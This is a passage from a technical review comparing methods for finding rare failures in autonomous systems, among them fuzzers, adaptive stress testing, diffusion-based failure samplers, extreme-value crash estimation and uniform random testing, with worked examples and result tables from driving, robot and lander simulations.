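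Random changes can easily produce impossible scenes, such as two cars in the same place. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) deals with this by encoding the simulator's rules as constraints. Its fuzzer, AutoFuzz, trains a neural network on past runs to predict which new tests will cause a violation. AutoFuzz slightly changes the less promising candidates to raise their predicted likelihood of a violation, then replaces any invalid test with the nearest valid one.

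In five driving scenarios, AutoFuzz found on average 10% to 39% more distinct traffic violations than the best competing method. When the researchers retrained one driving system on the failures, the number of violations fell by 75% to 100%. In these figures, a violation counts as distinct only if its settings differ from those of earlier ones by more than a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold would give a lower count, and two violations with very different settings could still come from the same fault.

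### Crashes that no system could avoid

Valid scenes can still lead to crashes that aren't the system's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. Ordinary adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures, the maximum they had asked for, and in all of them a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

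To fix this, they included blame in the reward. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance between road users, based on their speeds, response times and braking abilities. The rules also specify how each road user should respond if the distance becomes unsafe. A crash earned the full reward only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run.

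They tested this in a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most of the crashes. With the blame rule, the car behaved improperly in every crash, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

The blame rules in this study judge only how the car responds once the situation has become dangerous. A car that approached an icy crossing too fast and then braked as hard as it could might escape blame, although a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Whether the car is blamed also depends on the assumed response times and braking limits, which the researchers say need to be chosen carefully.

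Another approach is to check whether a different system can pass the same test. Pan and colleagues did this with their ideal brake. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a crash only if a separately trained system completes the test, which shows that the test was possible to pass. But this rule also discards avoidable crashes if both systems have the same weakness. In their driving simulations, the checking system failed 2.5% of random tests, and some of those tests may have been passable.

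Testers can also penalise the other simulated road users for breaking traffic laws, as Corso and colleagues note in their survey. That makes the traffic more orderly, but a heavy penalty could make the search miss crashes that begin with someone else's illegal turn, which a car still has to handle on real roads.

### The same failure many times

A search for the lowest score or the likeliest failure has little reason to look for a different one. Once it has found a good route to a crash, small variations on that route will usually score well too. Corso, Du and colleagues tried to counter this by giving the adversary more reward for a crash if the road users' paths differed from those in earlier crashes. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the mix of failures changed as follows:

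| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks into a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The new reward revealed two faults that the ordinary reward had missed, but 15 of the 25 failures were still unavoidable. Combining the new reward with the blame rule might have removed those 15, but the researchers didn't do this.

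Counting crashes can make this problem hard to see. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers, giving each 12 hours per task. One called MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks. In the driving simulator it found an average of 291, but they fell into only two groups when the researchers sorted them by how the car had behaved. Another method, based on a generative model, found 188 crashes in about ten groups. The five fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so a team that uses only one of them will probably miss failures that another would find. (How fuzzers compare with random testing is a separate question.)

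Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the goal. The tester divides the system's possible behaviours into a grid, and the search keeps the worst case found in each cell. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a simulated lunar lander, using a 50 × 50 grid based on where the lander first touched the ground and how fast it was descending.

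Suppose one of the cells, for fast landings far to the left, holds a test in which the lander scored 40 points. The search takes a stored test, slightly changes the initial push on the lander, and runs it. If the lander again comes down fast on the far left but scores only −90 points, the new test replaces the old one. If the lander touches down in a way that no earlier test produced, the search keeps the new test regardless of its score. The search can therefore keep a mild failure of a new kind even if it has already found more severe failures of other kinds.

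The method found almost three times as many kinds of failing behaviour as random testing for the lander, but showed no clear gain in variety for a walking robot or a simulated taxi. Even the lander's failures were less varied than they appeared on the grid. The lander touched down in many different places, but often seems to have then slid and crashed against the same edge of the terrain. The grid recorded only the first contact with the ground, so it didn't show that these runs ended alike.

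Mazouni and colleagues also tried novelty search, which ignores the score and looks only for new behaviour. It can work with pass/fail results as long as the tester can describe what the system did. It found more failures than the grid method on the walking robot but fewer on the other two tasks, and its results were less consistent.

### Learning to generate many kinds of failure

Testers can try to reproduce the whole range of failures, each as often as it would occur, instead of collecting failures one at a time. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) does this with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that starts chains from many points, so that separate chains can find separate failures. The method needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each disturbance would affect the outcome, which many simulators can't do.

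Diffusion models avoid this requirement. These neural networks, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that make a system fail.

The training moves towards failure in stages, as in the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several kinds of failure at once. The researchers label each simulation with its robustness score and train the model to produce disturbances that match a requested score. At each stage, they request scores between the current threshold and failure, then use the most dangerous 30% or 50% of the results to set the next threshold.

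To check the results, the researchers needed about 1,000 real failures for each of their five test problems. For a lunar lander with errors in its sensors, that took 2 billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, because it missed its landing pad only about once in 1.8 million runs. They then gave each method 100,000 runs to learn from. Coverage in the table is the share of real failures that had at least one generated failure close by:

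| Problem | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |

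Adaptive stress testing had the highest hit rate on the lander, but nearly all the failures it found were alike, as expected of a method that aims to find the single most likely failure. On the F-16 problem, which had 1,200 separate disturbances, the two older methods also had hit rates that varied widely across five attempts.

That diffusion model works for only one starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to any starting positions and speeds of two cars at a crossroads, with a separate model for each road the other car could come from. For one of these roads, 707 million random runs produced 1,028 crashes. After 16 hours of training, 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to a crash, while the cross-entropy method found none.

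On the other three roads, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the diffusion model's samples caused a crash. On one of them, its coverage was 43%, so more than half of the real crashes had no generated crash close by. The researchers knew this only because they had spent three weeks running random simulations on a computer cluster, with sensor errors large enough to make crashes reasonably frequent. For a much safer system, this check could be impractical, and testers would have no direct way to tell how many kinds of failure the generator had missed.

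An incomplete generator can still be useful. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a faster version that runs while the car is driving. It generates sensor errors that could cause a collision in the current traffic, and the car accounts for them when choosing what to do. In simulations of a crossroads, this car had fewer failures and delays than one with a standard controller.

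## When does a graded score make uniform sampling good enough?

Uniform sampling can be good enough when every run returns a graded score, because a tester can use the runs that pass to find where the system would fail. If one uniform draw in 1,000 fails, the tester can fit a pattern to the other 999 scores and follow it to the point of failure. Graded scores don't make failures more frequent, so they don't help a tester who only counts failures.

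For uniform sampling to be good enough, the graded score has to start getting worse well before a failure and keep getting worse as the failure gets nearer. Few parameters should matter, and each run should take few resources. Even then, the scores are more useful for fitting a model or choosing where to test next than for proving that a failure rate is very low.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

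Suppose a test has a single parameter *x*, which the tester draws uniformly from 0 to 1. The safety margin, the smallest gap in metres between the car and a pedestrian, is

$$m(x)=5(1-x)-0.005$$

The margin reaches zero at *x* = 0.999, so one uniform draw in 1,000 ends in a collision.

Fifty uniform tests have only about a 5% chance of including a collision. On average, the closest of them is at *x* = 0.98 and leaves a margin of 9 centimetres. But a tester who knows that the margin is linear in *x* can locate the failures from any two results. A test at 0.2 gives a margin of 3.995 metres and a test at 0.6 gives 1.995, so the margin shrinks by 5 metres per unit of *x* and will reach zero at 0.999. One more test, at 0.9995, would confirm this by producing a collision.

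A second car keeps a margin of exactly 5 metres until *x* = 0.999 and then crashes, perhaps because its camera fails at one extreme angle of the sun. Its failure rate is also 1 in 1,000, but fifty tests have a 95% chance of all returning 5 metres. A line fitted to those results would be flat and would predict that the car is safe everywhere. From the rule of three, the tester could conclude only that the failure rate is below 6%. The tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the crash.

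The car with the sudden fault even looks safer, because its average margin in the fifty tests would be 5 metres, compared with about 2.5 metres for the other car.

### How early the score has to change

Most scores fall between these two examples. They stay near normal over much of the range and start to drop at some distance from the failure. Let *w* be the share of uniform draws that score visibly worse than normal, including the draws that fail. A 95% chance of seeing at least one of these warnings takes about 3/*w* tests, just as a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/*p*.

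If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the margin starts to shrink in the last tenth of the range, about 30 tests are enough for a warning. If it starts to shrink only in the last hundredth, the tester needs about 300. If the score gives no warning, *w* equals *p* and the tester needs 3,000 tests again. A single warning shows only roughly where to look, and fitting a slope takes several warnings.

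The number of parameters that matter has a large effect on *w*. Suppose a failure needs every relevant parameter to be in the worst tenth of its range, and the score starts to drop once they are all in the worst three tenths:

| Parameters that matter | Draws that fail | Draws that give a warning | Tests for a 95% chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | about 32 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 123 | about 370 |
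| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 15,000 | about 46,000 |

With eight parameters, the score still cuts the number of tests by a factor of more than 6,000, but the warnings are also rare. A score that responds to each parameter separately would work better, because the tester could learn each one's effect without waiting for a bad combination.

Irrelevant parameters also make it harder to fit a surface to the scores, because a tester who doesn't know which parameters matter has to estimate an effect for each one. They don't affect a count of failures. A surface with squared terms and pairwise products has 15 coefficients for four parameters and 5,151 for a hundred. Fifty tests can't determine 5,151 coefficients without strong assumptions about which of them are zero.

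### When the score leads away from failures

A score can change early and still mislead testers. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from an attempt to repeat an earlier result. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) had reported that MORLOT, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, was significantly better than random testing at making a self-driving system break its safety requirements.

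Both teams tested TransFuser, a driving system based on a neural network, on three simulated routes. The adversary controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. At each step it chose one of 17 small changes, such as a little more throttle for the car in front. Random testing chose among the same changes at random. TransFuser had to meet six requirements, including staying in lane and not hitting the car in front. For most of them, the adversary's reward was 1 divided by the remaining distance to a violation, and 1,000,000 for the violation itself.

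Giamattei and colleagues discovered that the original software measured collisions differently for the two methods. MORLOT got credit for any collision that the simulator's sensors detected. Random testing got credit only if the calculated distance between the two objects fell to zero, and in most collisions it came close to zero without reaching it. The researchers ran random testing both ways, with 20 runs of four hours for each method on each route. The table gives the average number of violations per run:

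| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensors, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. They also broke about the same number of different requirements, at about the same speed. The learned adversary's apparent advantage had come from how the software counted collisions.

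MORLOT had graded scores for most of its goals but made poor use of them. It kept a table of how well each action had worked in each situation, but it described each situation by 19 exact numbers, so the same situation hardly ever came up twice and the table was rarely useful. It also wasted time on making the car hit fixed objects such as traffic lights. Attempts at this goal earned some of the highest rewards, but none of the 60 runs achieved it.

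To help the adversary, the researchers then replaced its table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the car in front. For roughly the first 50 minutes, while it was still choosing many of its actions at random, the adversary did no better than random testing. By the end of the four hours, it had found about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route.

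The reward explains the adversary's poor result on the left turn. The adversary learned to steer the car in front closer to the car under test, and the average gap between them shrank over time, but this seldom led to a collision there. Random testing did well almost by accident. Only 4 of the 17 changes affected the car in front, and they tended to cancel out, so that car drove nearly straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane. TransFuser then ran into it.

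Even where the adversary succeeded, the distance score explains only part of the result. On the right turn, the gap shrank and collisions rose, as intended. On the straight route, the adversary found more collisions although the gap was no smaller than in random testing, so the large bonus for a collision may explain most of the increase. Giamattei and colleagues suggest using an estimated probability of collision as the reward, which would account for speeds as well as distances.

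A misleading score does more harm to a guided search than to uniform sampling. The guided search uses the score to choose its tests, while uniform tests cover the whole range and will still hit a common failure that the score doesn't reflect. A team that doesn't yet know whether its score tracks real failures therefore has a good reason to start with uniform tests.

### Why a good fit isn't a certificate

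The measurements in the straight-line example were perfect. Suppose instead that each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but the tester still knows for certain whether the car touched the pedestrian. A line fitted to fifty uniform tests would then put the boundary at 0.999 with a standard error of about 0.006. That is almost six times the failure rate, so the tester can't tell whether failures make up 0.1% of the range, 1% or none of it.

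The fit is still an excellent guide to where to test next. If the tester draws 50 more tests from *x* above 0.98, where each has a 5% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 92%. With 100 uniform tests, it would be less than 10%. Subset simulation and Waymo's surrogate model use scores in much the same way.

Measuring the failure rate can take more tests with the score than without it. With a measurement error of 10 centimetres, it would take about 160,000 tests to place the boundary to within 0.0001, which would give the rate to within 10%. Counting collisions would take about 100,000 for the same precision. If the error were 1 centimetre, about 1,600 tests would be enough, provided the relationship were a straight line all the way to the failure. Fifty tests are too few to check that, because on average only one of them lands in the last 2% of the range.

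Uniform draws support such a fit better than draws from real use if real use covers only a narrow part of the range. Suppose that in real use *x* stays close to 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Fifty draws from real use would locate the boundary with about eight times the error of fifty uniform draws, because the tester would have to extend the fitted line far beyond the data. To get a failure rate for real use, the tester would still need to know how often *x* exceeds 0.999 on the road.

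Uniform sampling is rarely the most efficient way to use a score. With perfect measurements, a tester could find the failure in three tests, two to fit the line and one to confirm the failure. If each simulation takes a second, the other 47 tests add less than a minute, and a hundred computers can run all fifty at once because no test depends on another's result. If each test takes an hour on a track with a real car, those 47 tests add 47 hours of track time.

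All of this requires a score. Uesato and colleagues point out that adversarial testing normally needs either a dense signal or expert knowledge, so they turned to weaker agents when each run only passed or failed. Some systems have a score that testers can read directly, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers have a more formal way to predict failures from passing runs. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the most extreme values in a data set, to fit a curve to the near misses. They then extend the curve to the point where a near miss would become a crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, explains that this extra step matters because a count of near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is.

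*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version of the method, which uses time-to-collision as the score. It works as follows:

1. Record the lowest time-to-collision in each encounter.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it. These are the near misses.
3. For each near miss, calculate how far below the threshold it fell. A crash has a time-to-collision of zero, so it lies 1.5 seconds below.
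4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these distances, and read off the probability of reaching 1.5 seconds.

The fitted curve gives the probability that a near miss falls more than *y* seconds below the threshold:

$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets the shape of its tail. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 encounters are near misses, and that the fit gives σ = 0.4 seconds and ξ = −0.2. The probability that a near miss reaches 1.5 seconds, and so is a crash, is then 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The estimated crash rate is therefore about one in 100,000 encounters.

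The answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail. With σ held at 0.4, small changes in ξ have these effects:

| Shape ξ | Near misses that would be crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 250 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,000 |
| −0.30 | none, because the curve ends before it reaches a crash |

In a real fit, errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other. With 1,000 near misses, the estimated crash rate would be right to within a factor of about four, as long as the curve has the right form. Counting crashes in the same data would be less accurate, because 100,000 encounters would contain only one crash on average and might well contain none.

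According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, earlier studies found that this approach predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression models. Researchers have also begun to apply it to recordings from self-driving cars. Anis and colleagues, for example, used the cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk in near real time on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to the 2026 review.

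The method works without crash records, but only if crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the process varies smoothly enough for researchers to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This is plausible when a driver brakes a little late, since braking even later would turn the near miss into a crash, but much less plausible when a driver has fallen asleep or a car's camera never registers the pedestrian.

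Suppose late braking gives the near misses a shape of −0.25, so that it causes a crash about once in 6.5 million encounters. The car also has a camera fault that causes a crash once in a million encounters but no near misses. In a sample of 100,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that the fault never appears. Even if the curve fits the near misses perfectly, the true crash rate is more than seven times the estimate. The car whose margin stays at 5 metres until it crashes has the same problem, and a larger sample of near misses wouldn't solve it.

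The definition of a near miss also matters. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) treats near misses and collisions as extremes of ordinary interactions between road users, and warns that the probability of a conflict in its model is not the probability of a collision.

### Dense rewards in training

In a close parallel, reinforcement learning agents often explore by adding randomness to their actions. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning as largely a source of variety, because the agent's pursuit of reward otherwise determines what it samples.

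A dense reward makes this undirected exploration work much better. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row to reach an exit. If only reaching the exit earns a reward, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If every correct choice earns a point, a single attempt shows which choices were right. Like the safety margin, the points make unsuccessful attempts informative.

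A reward at every step may still give no information about rare conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied how to estimate the reward a fixed strategy will collect. In one experiment, an ordinary step earned about 1 point, and a rare event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 earned about 10,000. The rare event therefore added about 10 points per step on average, far more than the ordinary rewards, but the reward on almost every step contained no information about it.

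The researchers compared standard learning, in which the rare event occurred at its natural rate, with a method based on importance sampling. As it learned, their method adjusted the event's frequency in the simulator according to how much the event contributed to the total. They gave standard learning 2,300 steps for every step of their method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once, but standard learning's estimates were still less accurate.

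They also tested a simulated telecommunications network between ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years and undelivered traffic incurred large penalties. Their method made each link fail about every 54 days and settled quickly on an estimate. Standard learning reached the same value, but only in longer runs.

The standard method in that study, temporal difference learning, itself gets more information from uneventful runs. It updates the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one, without waiting for the run to end. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* analyses one form of the method for systems with a finite number of states. This form can estimate quantities related to rare events to a given relative accuracy with far less data than averaging the outcomes of whole runs. Testers can use a run that gets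 halfway to a failure, even without a defined safety margin, as long as they record the states along the way.

### Rare losses that training overlooks

An agent that is learning how to act can settle on a bad strategy because it rarely sees the consequences. In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated robot arm to reach as close as possible to a target, and gave each attempt a graded score based on its distance from the target. In one version of the task, some angles of the first joint carried a 5% chance of breaking it, which incurred a large penalty. Two standard learning methods solved the task when the joint couldn't break, but when it could, they quickly settled on poor strategies and didn't recover, even after 10,000 simulated attempts.

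The researchers' own method fitted a model of the cost as a function of both the arm's strategy and the conditions, and used it to choose which conditions to simulate next. They also tried a version with the same kind of model but random conditions. These are the costs of the final strategies in the joint-breaking task over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Median cost | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with chosen conditions | 7.7 | 16.7 |
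| Model, with random conditions | 15.4 | 102.7 |
| No model of the conditions, random draws | 100.6 | 106.7 |

Random draws were nearly good enough in a typical repetition, as long as the method had a model to use the scores. But in at least a quarter of the repetitions, the model with random draws ended with a cost above 100, about as bad as having no model of the conditions.

The absence of rare events doesn't guarantee that random sampling will do well. On one standard mathematical test problem without rare events, randomly drawn conditions gave a result only about 5% worse than chosen ones, and much better than an older method that also chose its conditions. On another, chosen conditions gave a far better result than random ones.

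The random draws in the studies by Frank and Paul followed the natural frequencies of the conditions. Uniform draws can give quite different results, because they may make a rare condition common. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot that had a 5% chance of damage whenever it moved faster than a set speed. Damage carried a large penalty and ended the run. When damage occurred at its natural frequency, the robot learned to exceed that speed, and its overall performance fell sharply after about 750 rounds of training.

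The guided method chose a new damage probability each round to improve learning as much as possible, and it mostly stayed near 50%. A simpler method drew the probability uniformly from 0% to 100% each round, which averages 50%. It learned more slowly at first but eventually matched the guided method. Fixing the probability anywhere from 30% to 70% also worked in the end.

Uniform draws worked less well for a simulated two-legged runner. In 98% of runs, the runner earned more reward the closer it came to a modest speed. In the other 2%, the target speed was twice as high and carried a large bonus. Although the reward was dense, a runner trained at these natural frequencies ignored the bonus. Drawing the frequency of the bonus runs uniformly did only slightly better, and the guided method did much better than both.

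### A billion fewer steps of driving

In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (August 2026), Koprulu, Paz and colleagues trained a single neural network to control all the vehicles in recorded traffic scenes. They compared sampling scenes uniformly with several rules that favoured those most useful for learning. In the main experiment, with 1,000 training scenes, choosing scenes adaptively reached 99% success on new scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and in 77% less time. Choosing the scenes this way took about 1% of the training time.

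One of the rules shows why this helps. If the vehicles reach their goals in a share *s* of attempts at a scene, the rule gives the scene a score of

$$s(1-s)$$

The score is highest when half the attempts succeed. It is zero for scenes that the network always or never solves, because the network can't learn from either kind what makes the difference between success and failure. Uniform sampling keeps selecting both kinds of scene.

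But the rewards in this study were sparse, as the researchers themselves say. A vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A vehicle that got most of the way to its goal earned no more than one that barely moved. A dense reward would have given the network something to learn from in scenes it couldn't yet solve, so uniform sampling might have wasted fewer steps. The study is good evidence against uniform sampling with sparse rewards, but it doesn't test uniform sampling with dense ones.

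The advantage continued with larger sets of scenes. With 10,000 scenes, the best rules needed over 55% fewer steps than uniform sampling to reach 99% success, and with 80,000 scenes the best rule improved efficiency by 72%. But at the largest scale, favouring scenes with many vehicles worked as well as the adaptive rules. The choice of rule also mattered, since one rule in the main experiment was only slightly better than uniform sampling.

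The 99% figure also measures learning speed more than safety. The new scenes came from recordings with about a second of logged driving, so the goals were roughly one second ahead, which left little time for anything to go wrong. A vehicle could also collide with something and still count as successful if it reached its goal.

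## When has random testing matched or beaten guided search?

Random testing has matched or beaten guided search mainly on tasks where failures are fairly common and each test is quick. A guided method takes time to choose its tests. Random testing can use that time to run several more tests if a simulation lasts a tenth of a second, but the delay hardly matters if a simulation lasts 20 seconds. The best recent comparisons use systems that fail at least once in about 200 random tests, so they don't show how the methods compare on much rarer failures.

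### The break-even rule

Suppose a tester has a fixed amount of time *T*. A random test takes time *c* and fails with probability *p*, so random testing finds *Tp*/*c* failures on average. A guided method has a hit rate *h* and takes time *c*′ per test, including the time it needs to choose the test, so it finds *Th*/*c*′. The guided method finds more failures only if

$$\frac{h}{p}>\frac{c'}{c}$$

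To find more failures than random testing in the same total time, a method that triples the hit rate has to take less than three times as long per test. If it also needs training before the first test, its hit rate has to be even higher to make up for the lost time. Training that uses half the time budget doubles the hit rate it needs.

How much guided search slows testing depends on the simulator as well as the search method. If choosing a test takes 0.2 seconds, that triples the time per test when the simulation takes 0.1 seconds, but adds only 1% when it takes 20 seconds.

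The rule is for testers who want to find as many failures as possible. It doesn't account for how varied the failures are, and it doesn't apply to estimating a failure rate.

### Twelve hours for each method

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison that illustrates the rule. They ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated each run five times. In the simplest task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the others, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground and a car drives through simulated city traffic. They chose agents that seldom failed by the field's standards. In 1,000 random tests, the failure rates were 1.1% for the hill car, 1.6% for the robot and 7.2% for the driving agent.

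These are the average results of four of the methods on the two harder tasks:

| Task | Method | Tests in 12 hours | Hit rate | Unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Random testing | 444,764 | 1.81% | 8,026 |
| Walking robot | MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 3.32% | 11,945 |
| Walking robot | Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 5.56% | 7,330 |
| Walking robot | Generative model | 100,906 | 1.04% | 1,050 |
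| Driving | Random testing | 2,377 | 6.61% | 157 |
| Driving | MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 15.19% | 291 |
| Driving | Quality-diversity search | 2,175 | 9.02% | 195 |
| Driving | Generative model | 2,380 | 7.92% | 188 |

On the walking robot, quality-diversity search had 3.07 times the hit rate of random testing, but random testing found more crashes because it ran 3.37 times as many tests in the same 12 hours. MDPFuzz had only 1.83 times the hit rate of random testing, but it was much faster than quality-diversity search. Random testing ran only 1.24 times as many tests as MDPFuzz, so MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes than random testing.

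The other three fuzzers had lower hit rates on the robot than random testing did, so they would have done worse even if choosing a test had taken no time. Two of them also discard their starting points quickly, and they ran out of tests within eight hours.

On the hill car, random testing found 5,731 crashes and MDPFuzz found 5,861, only 2% more. The other four fuzzers each found fewer than random testing.

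The ranking changed in the driving simulator, where a random test took about 18 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for the robot, so the time spent choosing tests made little difference. Quality-diversity search ran 70% fewer tests than random testing on the robot but only 8% fewer in the driving simulator. The generative model ran as many driving tests as random testing and found 20% more crashes, although on the robot it had found only about an eighth as many as random testing.

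MDPFuzz had by far the highest average in driving, at 291 compared with 157 for random testing. But its standard deviation across five repetitions was 55% of the mean, compared with 4.5% for random testing, so the gap is less than two standard errors. The generative model's smaller lead is more reliable because its results varied by only 9%.

The crash counts are also a poor measure of variety, because Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting conditions or the path differed at all. Sorted by behaviour, the driving crashes from random testing fell into about six groups, compared with two for MDPFuzz. On the walking robot, random testing produced about 16 groups, as many as quality-diversity search and slightly more than MDPFuzz.

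A small set of crashes can be more useful for retraining than a large one. The researchers retrained the walking robot on the crashes each method found, then tested it again with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz, which ends a test early if the robot's behaviour looks familiar, had found only 97 crashes in the main comparison. But only retraining on its crashes made the robot crash less under every method, with reductions from 2% to 80%. Retraining on the crashes from random testing made the robot crash less under five methods and slightly more under the sixth.

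### Guidance that didn't help

The MDPFuzz in that comparison is an updated version. The original, published in 2022, used a statistical model of the states the agent had already passed through, and favoured tests that led to unfamiliar states. Software testers call this coverage guidance. MDPFuzz's developers compared the fuzzer with and without this guidance, but didn't compare it with random testing.

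Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the software stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state, so new tests began where old ones had ended, and most were probably over almost at once. They rewrote the method from its published description and added the missing baseline. They then gave random testing and the fuzzer, with and without coverage guidance, 5,000 tests each on seven tasks.

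Both versions of the fuzzer found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, a lunar lander, all three methods did equally well. The lander failed in about 0.5% of cases, or about 25 times in 5,000 random tests. The researchers ran 4 million evenly spaced tests and found that its failures were clustered, with a dense patch in one corner of the range of starting conditions. They had suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would have given a guided search no pattern to follow. The fuzzer should have been able to exploit the clusters, but it didn't. Perhaps the lander's reward doesn't fall steadily as the starting conditions get closer to a cluster, but the study didn't test this.

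The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the guided version on every task, including 33% more in driving and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. Guidance also more than doubled the running time on every task except driving. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so guidance would have compared even less favorably if they had been given equal time instead.

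The simpler fuzzer spent most of its time running tests, so it would probably keep most of its lead over random testing in a timed comparison. Random testing also isn't always the fastest method per test, since in the aircraft task, drawing a new starting position took longer than slightly changing an old one.

The simpler fuzzer still uses a graded score. It more often mutates tests whose reward changes a lot when the settings change slightly, and it keeps a new test if the reward is lower than before. Without such a score, a guided search has little advantage over random testing. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018), in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, compared evolutionary and random search on 1,000 pieces of open-source software. The goal was to run as many branches of the code as possible, where a branch is one of the paths a program can take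 at a decision. Evolutionary search did better on branches where it could measure how close it was. For example, if a branch runs only when a number equals 5,000, then 4,990 is closer than 12. But it had no such measure for the vast majority of branches, so its overall advantage was much smaller than the researchers had expected.

### Why these results don't extend to rare failures

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of random tests, guided search can raise the hit rate by a factor of at most 1/*p*, because a hit rate can't exceed 100%. The limit is about 14 for the driving agent, which fails in 7.2% of random tests, 200 for the lander, and a million for a system that fails once in a million tests. Guided search therefore has less room to outperform random testing on systems that fail often.

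They also make speed look more important than it is. On the walking robot, guided search tripled the hit rate, but each test took 3.37 times as long, which cancelled out the gain. The same slowdown would hardly have mattered for the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested, because a failure predictor cut the median number of tests needed to find the first fall from 110,000 to 33.

If the walking robot failed only once in a million tests, 12 hours of random testing would have a 36% chance of finding a single failure. In the driving simulator, the chance would be about 0.2%. Random testing can't do well at that failure rate, but the fuzzers might not do any better. They work by changing earlier tests, and if no early test comes close to a failure, they have no promising test to change. The two studies can't show whether such rare failures would hurt random testing or the fuzzers more.

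### Random and partition testing

Software engineers have argued about random testing since the 1970s. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two early textbooks. One called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while the other recommended it for the final stage of testing.

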